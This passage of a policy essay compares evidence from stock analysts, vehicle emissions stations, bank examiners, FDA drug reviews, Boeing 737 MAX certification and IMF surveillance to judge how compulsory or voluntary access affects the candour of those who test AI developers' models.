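A bonus for accuracy could backfire if the only way to judge a tester's accuracy is to compare its conclusions with another tester's, because the bonus would then reward agreement. A tester that found a strange and alarming behaviour might leave it out for fear that the second tester wouldn't confirm it. It would be safer to base the bonus on whether testers ran the tests they said they ran.

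Surprise visits are also harder to arrange in AI testing. Factories knew when their auditors would come and could have run more cleanly that day, but the repeat visits came without warning. An AI developer usually has to set up a tester's access, so it knows when the testing will happen and which version of the model the tester will see. Embedded evaluators with continuous access could partly avoid this problem.

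Random assignment also has a drawback, because a new tester has to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when getting to know a client takes a lot of work. The American Accounting Association describes a laboratory experiment in which sceptical auditors put in more effort than others when they kept the same partner for 20 rounds, but less when they had to rotate. For AI, a fixed term of several years might be better than a new tester for every model, provided the developer couldn't end it early.

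Independence doesn't guarantee competence either. Palmarozzo, Short and Toffel (2020), in *Auditor Independence and Outsourcing*, studied a global clothing brand that audited its business partners. The brand's own auditors did better than independent ones, and the independent auditors improved when the brand used both. The brand was auditing other companies, not itself, so the finding doesn't support letting AI developers audit their own models. It does suggest that a government that hires private testers should keep some of its own, who could repeat part of the work and would be able to recognize a good test.

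## Statistical studies of analysts, vehicle testers, bank examiners and drug reviewers

Gujarat let researchers reassign inspectors at random, but governments rarely do. Most other evidence comes from studies in which economists used a rule change, a fixed timetable or an accident of geography in place of an experiment. These studies cover stock analysts, who had no right to the information they relied on, and several groups of inspectors who carry out compulsory checks.

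### Analysts who depended on managers

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings and advise investors whether to buy or sell the shares. In the 1990s they often got private information from company managers, who could stop talking to them at any time. An analyst who told investors to sell might therefore lose information needed for the next forecast, much as an AI tester who publishes a harsh report might lose access to the next model.

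Managers could restrict an analyst's access without banning them outright. In the University of Washington's *Stock analysts likely punished for unfavorable recommendations* (2006), the accounting researcher Dawn Matsumoto describes managers ignoring analysts' calls, cancelling meetings and refusing to take their questions during conference calls. These tactics are hard to prove because a manager can always claim to have been busy.

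Private hints from companies to analysts leave no public record, so Chen and Matsumoto (2006), in *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations*, looked for the hints' effect on forecasts. For roughly 20,000 recommendations from September 1993 to June 2002, they compared each analyst's accuracy, relative to other analysts, before and after the recommendation. Suppose two analysts usually miss a company's earnings by five cents a share. One upgrades the company and the other downgrades it. If the first then misses by three cents and the second still misses by five, the company may have started telling the first one more.

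Analysts' forecast accuracy improved significantly more after they upgraded a recommendation than after they downgraded one, though downgrading didn't necessarily make their forecasts worse. Chen and Matsumoto also checked how often analysts issued forecasts independently of other analysts after changing a recommendation, and the results were consistent with this.

The pattern could also arise without companies rewarding analysts for praise. An analyst who has just upgraded a company may study it more closely because clients want to buy the shares. Or the analyst may have learned something first that led to both the upgrade and the better forecast.

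### What the rule of 2000 adds

Regulation Fair Disclosure (Regulation FD) took effect in the United States on 23 October 2000. If a company gives important unpublished information to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade on it, the company must also give it to the public, at the same time if the disclosure was intentional and promptly if it was accidental.

The threat of losing access was one of the stated reasons for the rule. In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, worried that analysts might slant their reports to keep receiving private information. It cited accounts of companies shutting critical analysts out of calls and meetings.

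The advantage of favourable analysts disappeared after Regulation FD took effect in October 2000. This makes the study much more informative, because the other explanations don't predict the change. Analysts could still work harder on companies they had upgraded, but they could no longer legally get important private information from them.

The evidence is still weaker than a clean before-and-after comparison. Only about 20 of the study's 106 months came after the rule, so a smaller advantage could have remained undetected. Share prices were also falling for much of the post-rule period, which may have changed how managers and analysts behaved. The university's own summary concludes only that the rule "may be marginally effective".

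The study also can't show how many analysts softened their ratings, writing "hold" when they believed "sell". It suggests only that companies punished critical analysts by giving them less information. Matsumoto thought analysts who expected to lose information would be less inclined to publish a negative report, which is the same reasoning as in the earlier worked example. Westphal and Clement (2008) examined whether retaliation against one analyst also deters others from giving the company a negative rating. If the same happens among AI testers, a developer could influence several of them by expelling one.

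Chen and Palmon come closer to measuring what analysts published. They find that recommendations responded more evenly to good and bad news after Regulation FD and the Global Settlement of 2003, an agreement that aimed to reduce analysts' conflicts of interest. We would expect this if analysts had become less afraid of giving bad news, although it is hard to know how much each reform contributed.

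Regulation FD did not end all private contact. Green, Jame and colleagues (2015) raise the possibility that subtler kinds of access still gave some analysts an advantage. They studied investor conferences hosted by the analysts' own brokerage firms. A manager at such a conference can't legally reveal next quarter's profits, but can still choose whom to meet.

### Banning private access is different from compelling it

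Regulation FD and compulsory AI testing remove the access threat in different ways. In the earlier worked example, compulsory testing sets the chance of losing access (q) to zero. Regulation FD reduces the value of that access (v), because an analyst who is left out of a private conversation loses little if everybody gets the important information anyway.

A ban on private access would work badly for AI, because testers can do much less with public information than analysts can. If testers limited to public products could examine 40% of serious problems and published everything they found, the public would learn of at most 40%, compared with 45% in the original voluntary example.

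A closer equivalent to Regulation FD would be a rule that a developer who gives one tester access must offer the same access to every qualified tester. The developer could then no longer punish a single critic by denying it access, but it could avoid the rule by giving no one access. Companies and their lawyers made a similar objection to the SEC, warning that firms afraid of violating Regulation FD would stop talking to outsiders. Other commenters replied that market pressure would keep companies talking. Investors may well be able to insist on hearing from a company whose shares they own, but AI testers have no comparable leverage over a developer.

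The Commission received nearly 6,000 letters about Regulation FD, most of them from individual investors who wanted the rule. By Olson's argument, such people should mostly stay quiet, because each has little at stake. The public can evidently mobilise when a rule is easy to understand and the unfairness is obvious, but an AI testing threshold expressed in computing operations is unlikely to attract as many letters.

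Industry groups, lawyers and others got several changes. The final rule covers only senior officials and staff who regularly deal with investors or market professionals, excludes foreign companies, and makes clear that investors can't use it to sue. The Commission can penalise a company for misjudging whether information is important only if the company knew it was important or was reckless in not knowing. The lobbying narrowed the rule but didn't remove its central duty or defeat its purpose.

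Some commenters had asked for voluntary best practices instead. The Commission welcomed a February 2000 survey's finding that most responding companies had opened some of their conference calls to individual investors. But it pointed out that all the incidents it cited had happened after it began drawing attention to the problem, some of them even after it proposed the rule. The prospect of regulation had improved companies' behaviour, as Segerson and Miceli's model predicts, but had not stopped the worst conduct.

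### Emissions tests that drivers can shop for

New York State requires drivers to have their cars' emissions tested and lets them choose the testing station. Most stations are private garages, petrol stations or car dealers. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 to see whether stations with more competitors passed more cars.

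Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with a rise of 0.089 percentage points in a car's chance of passing, after adjusting for the car's age, model and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Since only 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one fewer failure in every 80. The first competitor seemed to have about three times the effect of the average one.

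A station's income from the test gave it little reason to cheat, since the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Stations stood to earn more from future repair work, which could be worth more than $2,000 a year for a single car, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year. An AI auditor could face the same temptation if it also sold consulting to the developer. A rule that the audit fee can't depend on the result, as in Illinois, would not remove that temptation.

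Bennett and colleagues have three good answers to the obvious rival explanation, which is that busy districts differ from quiet ones. Cars in busy districts might be in better condition in ways that the data don't show, or mechanics there might learn tricks from the garage next door.

The first comes from 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as those of police departments, universities and utilities. These stations had no customers to lose, and they didn't become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. If better cars or shared tricks explained the pattern, these stations would probably have shown it too.

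The second relies on a difference in how the test treats older and newer cars. A mechanic can hide a fault by clearing the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, which take a lot of driving to set again. Cars from before the 2001 model year could pass with two indicators unset, while newer cars were allowed only one, so older cars were much easier to pass dishonestly. Competition raised the pass rate of older cars and had almost no effect on that of newer ones.

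Finally, competition made no clear difference for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.

The paper still does not claim that competition caused the leniency, because stations choose where to open. The effect is also small compared with total cheating. The paper estimates that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a nearby competitor, about 2% of the roughly two million failures in the data. Earlier studies of tailpipe tests in California, Mexico and New York estimated that between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed passed fraudulently. But 0.2 miles is a very narrow definition of a market. Drivers can easily go further for a lenient test, so a station with no close neighbour was still competing for customers.

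Licensing and inspections didn't stop the leniency. In 2010 the state audited stations nearly 7,000 times, openly or undercover, and these audits and customers' complaints led it to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109. The same could happen under the FRONTIER Act, which would license AI testers but let each developer pick one.

New testing stations are particularly relevant to AI because, when Illinois's audit requirement starts in 2028, most commercial AI auditors will be new to the work and competing for a handful of clients. In areas with no competitors, stations in their first year were slightly stricter than established ones. But each additional competitor raised new stations' pass rates by about 0.29 percentage points, roughly four times the increase at established stations. New stations had few regular customers and couldn't attract more by charging less, because the state fixed prices,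 and about 40% closed within a year.

The fixed price is relevant to proposals to standardise auditors' fees. A fixed fee stops developers from paying auditors more for a good result, but if developers can still choose their auditor, it also removes price as a legitimate way for auditors to compete. Some would compete on quality or speed, and others on leniency. Gujarat's reform avoided this problem by both fixing the fee and assigning the auditor.

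### Two examiners for the same bank

American banks can't refuse an examination, and for many of them the law also determines which regulator conducts the next one. Since the mid-1990s, federal and state examiners have alternated at many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this rotation to compare how the two groups rated the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

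Both sets of examiners visit the bank, review its loans, meet its managers and rate it from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The timetable doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so the comparison avoids the usual problem that troubled banks may end up with a particular regulator. If federal examiners are tougher on average, it is unlikely to be because they visit in worse years.

Federal examiners were clearly tougher. In these comparisons, they came from either the Federal Reserve, the central bank, or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. If both sides had been equally strict, each figure below would be close to 50%.

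| Examiners compared | Share of downgrades made by federal examiners | Share of upgrades made by federal examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve and states | 73% | 35% |
| FDIC and states | 60% | 46% |
| All banks in the study | 62% | 45% |

The average rating worsened by about 0.07 points after the first federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 after the state examination that followed. These shifts are small because ratings rarely change, but the gap between federal and state examiners was about a third of the standard deviation in a typical bank's rating over time. The gap was largest for management quality, where examiners probably have the most discretion. AI audits will depend heavily on similar judgements, such as whether a developer takes its own safety rules seriously.

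Banks also reported more bad loans, held more capital and made lower profits under federal examiners. Some began adjusting their books in the two quarters before a federal visit. An AI developer that knows which auditor is due might similarly make changes before the audit.

It is harder to say which examiners were right. Federal examiners could have been too harsh, or the two could have worked well together, with the friendlier state examiners learning more from banks. Agarwal and colleagues think leniency was the problem. States where the gap was wider had more bank failures, and banks there had repaid less of the government money they received in the financial crisis. They also found that lending grew no more slowly under federal examiners, so strictness did not obviously hurt borrowers, at least in the short run.

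The evidence linking state leniency to bank failures is weaker than the evidence that state and federal ratings differ. The strongest explanation *Inconsistent Regulators* found for state leniency was local unemployment, and a bad local economy could make examiners gentler and, separately, make banks fail. At individual banks, a larger gap between past federal and state ratings went with a 40% higher chance of becoming a "problem bank", but that outcome is itself a rating, because a problem bank is one that examiners have rated 4 or 5. The published version of the paper is more careful than the 2013 draft, and says only that inconsistency "may" make regulation less effective.

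The explanation for the leniency also changed between drafts. In the first version, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) wrote that capture by the industry could explain some of the differences between states. A year later they found no support for corruption as a cause, including regulators' hope of a job in the industry, and pointed instead to concern for the local economy and a shortage of money and skilled staff.

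An examiner who goes easy on a bank to protect local jobs gives it a better rating than it deserves, but hasn't necessarily been captured, since the industry may have had no part in the decision. Something similar could happen in AI if a government that wanted data centres and investment asked its own testers to assess the companies offering them. Guaranteed access would make no difference, and the testers might believe they were serving the public.

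The shortage of skilled staff also suggests that some state examiners missed problems rather than hiding them. An honest tester with full legal access but too few experts can produce the same clean report as a captured one.

Rotation itself may have weakened supervision. Before it began, federal and state examiners examined many of these banks together. Afterwards, the banks' ratings improved compared with those of similar banks outside the scheme, and they reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* notes that the conventional view of rotation had been much more favourable. Given the other results, the more likely explanation seems to be that strict examiners had less effect because they came half as often, though the improvement could be real if rotation freed banks from pointless paperwork. Having a government tester and a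 private one take turns with an AI developer might therefore be worse than sending the stricter one every time.

Some banks can also change regulators by changing their charter. In 2007, after regulators had begun to scrutinise its property appraisals and criticise some of its riskier loans, the mortgage lender Countrywide became a savings institution and came under a different federal agency. Supervision was compulsory throughout, but Countrywide had a say in who supervised it. AI developers could have a similar choice if a federal law let them satisfy a state's requirements by passing a milder federal audit.

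### Drug reviews against a deadline

No company can sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, and the company can't hire a different reviewer. This is much stronger compulsion than any American AI law imposes. Since 1992, however, companies have paid fees that help fund the reviews.

The fees don't depend on whether the FDA approves the drug, so a reviewer can't earn more for the agency by approving it. The industry has influence because it helps negotiate the terms. The fee law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the fees and its review targets with the industry's trade associations. Congress then turns the result into law. If the renewal failed, the agency would lose money it needs to pay its reviewers, so it has a strong reason to reach a deal.

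The companies wanted faster decisions and got them. In 1997 Congress shortened the target for a standard review to 10 months and kept the six-month target for priority drugs, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008). The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 by 2001. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* explains that the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs on time, although no law requires it to meet the deadline.

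Critics said from the start that the fees made the FDA too dependent on the companies. But faster reviews also help patients waiting for a drug, and some patients' groups have pressed for speed as hard as the industry has. So the shorter deadlines would show that the industry captured the FDA only if they made its decisions worse.

In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn used approval times for new drugs reviewed between 1950 and 2004 to study how the timing of approvals changed once there were deadlines. They also found that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have safety problems later.

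The FDA objected immediately. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the agency was preparing a rebuttal. The FDA later found mistakes in the data, which Carpenter acknowledged in a letter to the journal while saying that the FDA's own records also contained errors. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, the 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem, such as one leading to a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. Carpenter maintained that the link with deadlines still held.

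Fifteen per cent of 88 is about 13 drugs. If the records had put four of those 13 in the wrong group, the rate would fall to about 11%. With so few cases, a dispute over a few dates could change the rate substantially, so the exact size of the effect is much less certain than in the studies of cars or banks.

Even with perfect records, the deadline might not be the cause of later safety problems. A drug with a worrying side effect takes longer to review, so it is more likely to still be under review when the deadline approaches, and the same side effect might later lead to a warning. Drugs approved just before the deadline would then have a worse safety record however carefully the FDA reviewed them. The change in timing after 1992 is good evidence that the deadlines affected when the FDA made decisions, but weaker evidence that they made the decisions worse.

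According to Psychiatric Times, Carpenter and his co-authors argued that more staff and less reliance on deadlines could make reviews just as efficient without the extra risk. They didn't recommend ending the fees. Their argument applies even more to the CAISI deadline in OpenAI's proposal of June 2026. A drug stays off the market while its review is late, so a reviewer with a serious doubt can protect the public by missing the deadline. Under OpenAI's proposal, a late evaluation would give the public no protection, and a hurried one might give little more.

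The drug fees also show a weakness in the plan for a common fund that would pay AI testers. If the law behind the fund expired every five years, developers could use each renewal to ask for shorter assessments or a narrower scope in return for their support, without having to influence any tester. A permanent levy set by a formula would give them fewer chances to do this.

### How to run a fair comparison for AI

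Of these four groups, only the analysts could lose their access, so only their study bears directly on the threat of losing it. The study supports the claim that companies will reward praise with information if the law lets them, and suggests that a law can at least reduce the practice. But it can't be used to estimate the size of the threat for AI testers, because an analyst shut out by one company can still read its public accounts and write about many other companies, whereas an AI tester may have no alternative.

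The other studies show leniency, or something that looks like it, among inspectors who were in no danger of losing access. The causes differed in each case, so no single reform would address them all. Assigning drivers to stations would stop them from shopping around for a lenient one, but state bank examiners were lenient even though a timetable assigned them to banks. Better pay might make bank examiners less lenient, but it would not remove the deadlines that drug reviewers face.

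This doesn't show that compulsion produces more leniency than voluntary access. Economists can study compulsory checks in detail because the law creates millions of records in a standard form, but nobody has a comparable record of the stock recommendations that analysts softened. The effect sizes aren't comparable either, since one study measures forecast accuracy, another the share of cars that pass, and another a five-point rating.

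The design of the bank study may be the most useful thing for AI. If the European Commission sent experts to examine a model that UK AISI had also tested under a voluntary deal, researchers could compare the two reports. But the Commission would probably choose models that already worried it, so its experts would have more to criticise even if they were no more candid. A fixed timetable would solve that problem. A law could require each developer to be assessed every six months, alternately by a tester it chose and one assigned by an independent body. With five developers, that would produce 30 reports in three years, 15 of each kind.

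That is a tiny sample next to 28 million emissions tests. The study would also compare only two versions of compulsory testing, so it wouldn't settle whether either is better than a voluntary deal. It could still show whether testers chosen by developers were consistently gentler with the same companies. It would cost almost nothing beyond the assessments, as long as the law required testers to record their conclusions on a common scale.

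## Official inquiries into aircraft certification and IMF surveillance

Testing stations in New York passed more cars when they had rivals nearby, but the data don't show what happened between mechanics and customers. Official inquiries can get closer to this kind of detail because investigators can demand documents and question staff. Two inquiries examined overseers with compulsory access: the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the Boeing 737 MAX before two fatal crashes, and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviewed the largest economies before the 2008 financial crisis. Both inquiries followed a disaster, so they can't show how often compulsory oversight fails.

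### Boeing's employees as the FAA's inspectors

An American manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the FAA has certified the design. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the safety rules and the FAA must confirm it, but the law lets the FAA delegate much of the checking to the manufacturer's own engineers. The FAA used to appoint these engineers individually, and each dealt regularly with an FAA official. In 2005 it set up a programme that authorised whole companies instead. Boeing then appointed and managed its own representatives, about 1,500 of them by the time of the 737 MAX, and they dealt with the FAA's experts through Boeing's managers.

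The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) cites an engineer who had worked under both systems. Under the old one, engineers knew they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The engineer thought that check had gone. (An embedded AI evaluator at least has an employer other than the developer.)

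The FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, so each engineer had about 60 representatives to oversee. In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it certified the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

### What the FAA knew about the software

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which could make the nose pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down automatically. MCAS relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors that measure the angle of the oncoming air. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to raise it. This happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed all 346 people on board.

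| Date | What happened at Boeing | What reached the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and found the result "catastrophic" | Nothing, though four authorised representatives came to know of it |
| June 2013 | Staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because a "new function" could mean more certification work and pilot training | No sign that the representative who agreed told the FAA about the plan |
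| December 2015 | A representative asked whether one faulty sensor could trigger MCAS | Nothing |
| March 2016 | Managers approved a more powerful version of MCAS | FAA test pilots learned of it, but the office that agreed to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual did not |
| June 2016 | A representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly | Nothing |

The simulator result mattered because federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing's representatives had no specific duty to report the result. Boeing disputes the House committee's account of the 2013 meeting and says its staff agreed to keep using the name MCAS, but the committee points out that the same record limits the name to internal use.

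The FAA had a legal right to examine the design and could refuse to certify it. Neither power helped much, because nobody at the agency knew the simulator result existed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021), the FAA first saw the full details of how MCAS worked in January 2019, after the first crash.

Capture doesn't explain all of this. The FAA's test pilots knew about the more powerful version of MCAS and didn't tell their colleagues, which looks like ordinary bad communication. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay a criminal penalty of $243.6 million over charges that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a company can deceive an independent regulator too. Still, delegation made deception easier, because many of the people best placed to notice it worked for Boeing.

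### Pressure on the people doing the checks

In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39% of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Seven internal Boeing audits in 2018 and 2019 found no breach of the rules on undue pressure, though one noted that some representatives doubted that reporting pressure would end well for them. The survey and audit findings are compatible, since a manager can make an engineer anxious without breaking a rule.

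The FAA's own engineers were independent of Boeing, but their managers could overrule them. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer, testified that a colleague had proposed a steel container for the lithium batteries on the Boeing 787. Managers left the decision to Boeing's representatives, who concluded that the batteries needed no enclosure. After two incidents of fire and smoke in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and then required the container. On the 737 MAX, at least six FAA specialists refused to support the agency's plan for approving the rudder cable, which fragments from an exploding engine could cut. A safety review panel also objected, but senior managers overruled both the panel and the specialists.

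Many FAA staff thought such decisions were part of a pattern. In a survey that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the wider safety organisation's staff took part, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond.

The committee blamed the crashes partly on "regulatory capture". Its Democratic staff wrote the report, which the committee's Republicans called "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The claim of capture is still better supported here than in most disputes over AI, because the committee had internal records from Boeing and the FAA and found similar decisions on two aircraft. In February 2021 the Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed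 the established process, but that the process was deficient and Boeing's representatives lacked adequate independence.

### The case for delegation

The FAA couldn't have done all this work itself. Its certification service has about 1,350 staff to oversee some 1,600 manufacturers. Boeing's chief engineer on the 787 said certifying it took 200,000 hours. The 24 engineers in the FAA's Boeing office would have needed more than four years of full-time work to do it. Boeing's employees also know its aircraft better than any official could, and aviation regulators around the world delegate for the same reasons.

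A special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary found in January 2020 that delegation was appropriate and effective, but it wanted the representatives to be completely independent when they acted for the FAA. Supporters of delegation can also cite the safety record, since American airlines had a single passenger death between 2010 and 2018. However, that figure excludes both MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines.

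The FAA meant to delegate routine work and review the new and dangerous parts itself. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but it requires the agency to recognise what is new and dangerous. The FAA initially kept the job of reviewing the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated it to Boeing, which had never classified the software as critical to safety. An AI tester who relied on a developer's summary to decide which models to examine would have the same problem.

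The staff shortage was also partly a political choice. The certification service costs about $260 million a year, while Boeing's gross profit in 2018 was nearly $20 billion.

### How the industry shaped the rules

Manufacturers had influenced the delegation rules for years. An FAA advisory committee recommended the company-wide system in 1998 after asking the industry for its views. In 2012 another committee, co-chaired by the FAA and Boeing, made recommendations that led the FAA to expand the system. The FAA's co-chair, Ali Bahrami, had become a vice president of the manufacturers' trade association by 2016 and was the FAA's head of aviation safety by 2020. His career is a clear example of the revolving door, though it doesn't prove that he favoured anyone.

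Boeing's biggest success came in the 2018 law that renewed the FAA's authority. The New York Times' *Before Deadly Crashes, Boeing Pushed for Law That Undercut Oversight* (2019) traced it to a few paragraphs in a 463-page bill. The old text, preserved by CustomsMobile, required the FAA to "delegate fully" the functions listed in a company's procedures manual, with an exception for safety. International Business Times' *Boeing 737 MAX Crashes* relays that Boeing helped write a report that congressional aides used while drafting the law, and that the company's campaign presented the FAA's slowness as a threat to its ability to compete with Airbus. Like the drug-review fees, the FAA's authority must be renewed every few years, which gives the industry regular chances to ask for changes.

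President Trump signed the law in October 2018, a few weeks before the first crash. It can't have caused either crash, because the FAA had already certified the MAX in March 2017, but it is evidence of what Boeing wanted from Congress when few voters were paying attention.

In December 2020, after the crashes, Congress repealed two of the 2018 provisions and made it illegal to interfere with the representatives' work. The FAA now approves each representative. According to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Title V ACSAA Section By Section*, it can't delegate work on critical features such as flight controls until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act Summary* (2020) adds that neither the FAA nor a company may stop representatives from talking to FAA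 staff. The law also authorised $27 million a year, about a tenth of the certification service's budget, to recruit and keep experts.

The law left delegation in place, as FLYING's *Briefing March 2021* (2021) noted, and Boeing still pays the representatives. Two months after the law passed, the inspector general warned that Boeing's arrangements might still not fully address undue pressure.

### Reviews that no member can refuse

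The IMF lends to governments in trouble and monitors the economies of all its members. It calls this monitoring surveillance. Each member must accept regular reviews, usually once a year. IMF economists meet officials, study the figures and write a report for the Fund's board, on which the largest economies have the most votes. The Fund generally needs a member's consent to publish the report.

The IMF's surveillance failed badly before 2008. *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011), by the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, which does not answer to the Fund's management, examined surveillance from 2004 to 2007. Its summary, *Evaluation of Run-Up to Crisis* (2011), concludes that the Fund was overconfident and gave members too little warning of the risks. As late as the summer of 2008, the Fund's managers believed that the United States had avoided a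 hard landing.

According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the Fund's views on the United States paralleled the Federal Reserve's, even when the housing and financial markets were obviously under strain. The Fund also supported the American approach to regulation, which had encouraged unregulated markets to grow.

Tax Research UK's *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011) quotes the evaluators' main explanation, which was "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture" and a general belief that rich countries were unlikely to have a major financial crisis. Economists who sincerely shared that belief had no harsh findings to soften.

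But the Independent Evaluation Office also found that Fund staff censored themselves. Many thought there were limits to how far they could criticise the largest members, and expected the Fund's management to side with the government in a dispute. Some senior staff feared that strong dissent could ruin a career. The evaluators thought self-censorship was significant even when no government had applied open pressure.

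Most forecasters outside the Fund missed the crisis too, so the bad forecasts are weak evidence of capture. The staff's accounts of self-censorship are better evidence, although people explaining a famous failure have a reason to say they had private doubts. Dissent was also possible. Raghuram Rajan, then the Fund's chief economist, warned publicly in 2005 that financial innovation might be making the world riskier, though his warning had little effect on the reviews.

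Before the crisis, the Fund's detailed assessments of members' financial systems were voluntary, and the United States didn't complete its first until 2010. Only the compulsory review covered the country where the crisis began, and that review lacked candour.

### What changed at the IMF

The Fund's staff response, IMF (2011), lists several reforms the Fund introduced: an early warning exercise, reports on how the largest economies affect others, and compulsory financial stability assessments for the most important financial centres. The staff hoped for frank discussion of weaknesses, "at least in private" when it couldn't be public. A private warning can help if the government acts on it, but it does not alert the investors, voters or other countries that would suffer from the same crisis.

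Later evaluations suggest that the reforms improved the Fund's work but didn't fully resolve doubts about its candour. In June 2011 the office published a study of the Fund's research, only four months after the crisis evaluation and too soon to test any reform. Duck of Minerva's *Groupthink at the IMF?* (2011) reports that academics and national officials thought the research tended to reach predetermined conclusions. The office's 2016 evaluation of the Greek, Irish and Portuguese crises found that the Fund had shared a widespread belief that "Europe is different" and that sudden stops in lending couldn't happen inside the euro area. This was largely the same mistake that the crisis evaluation had identified, and it dated from the same years. In 2019 the office judged that the Fund had substantially improved its financial surveillance, but that its quality and impact were still uneven.

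### What each overseer still needed

The FAA depended on Boeing for information and labour, and on Congress for its powers and budget. Boeing could therefore weaken oversight by lobbying for more delegation, without refusing an inspection. The IMF had its own economists, and no government wrote its own review. But the Fund needed its members' consent to publish and their support to function, and managers who answered to those members decided staff promotions.

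Voluntary access would probably have made both problems worse. A company that withheld a simulator result from a regulator that could ground its aircraft would have been very unlikely to share it with a regulator that lacked that power. The IMF's economists would have had even more reason to soften their criticism if a government could have cancelled the next review.

The MAX case exposes a weakness in access rights that depend on the tester's requests, such as those in the EU and Illinois laws. An AI auditor can't ask for the logs of a failed internal test it doesn't know about. The House committee saw Boeing's silence about its simulator result as a strong reason for a duty to disclose. An equivalent duty for AI developers would require them to hand over any result that contradicted an assumption in their safety case, whether or not a tester had asked for it. A developer could still hide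 an important result among thousands of trivial ones, so the testers would need enough staff to read them.

The IMF's problem is harder to solve by law. A right to publish without consent would stop a government from blocking a critical report, but it wouldn't help if the economists had already toned down the draft. It might also make officials more guarded in meetings, leaving the Fund with less to report.
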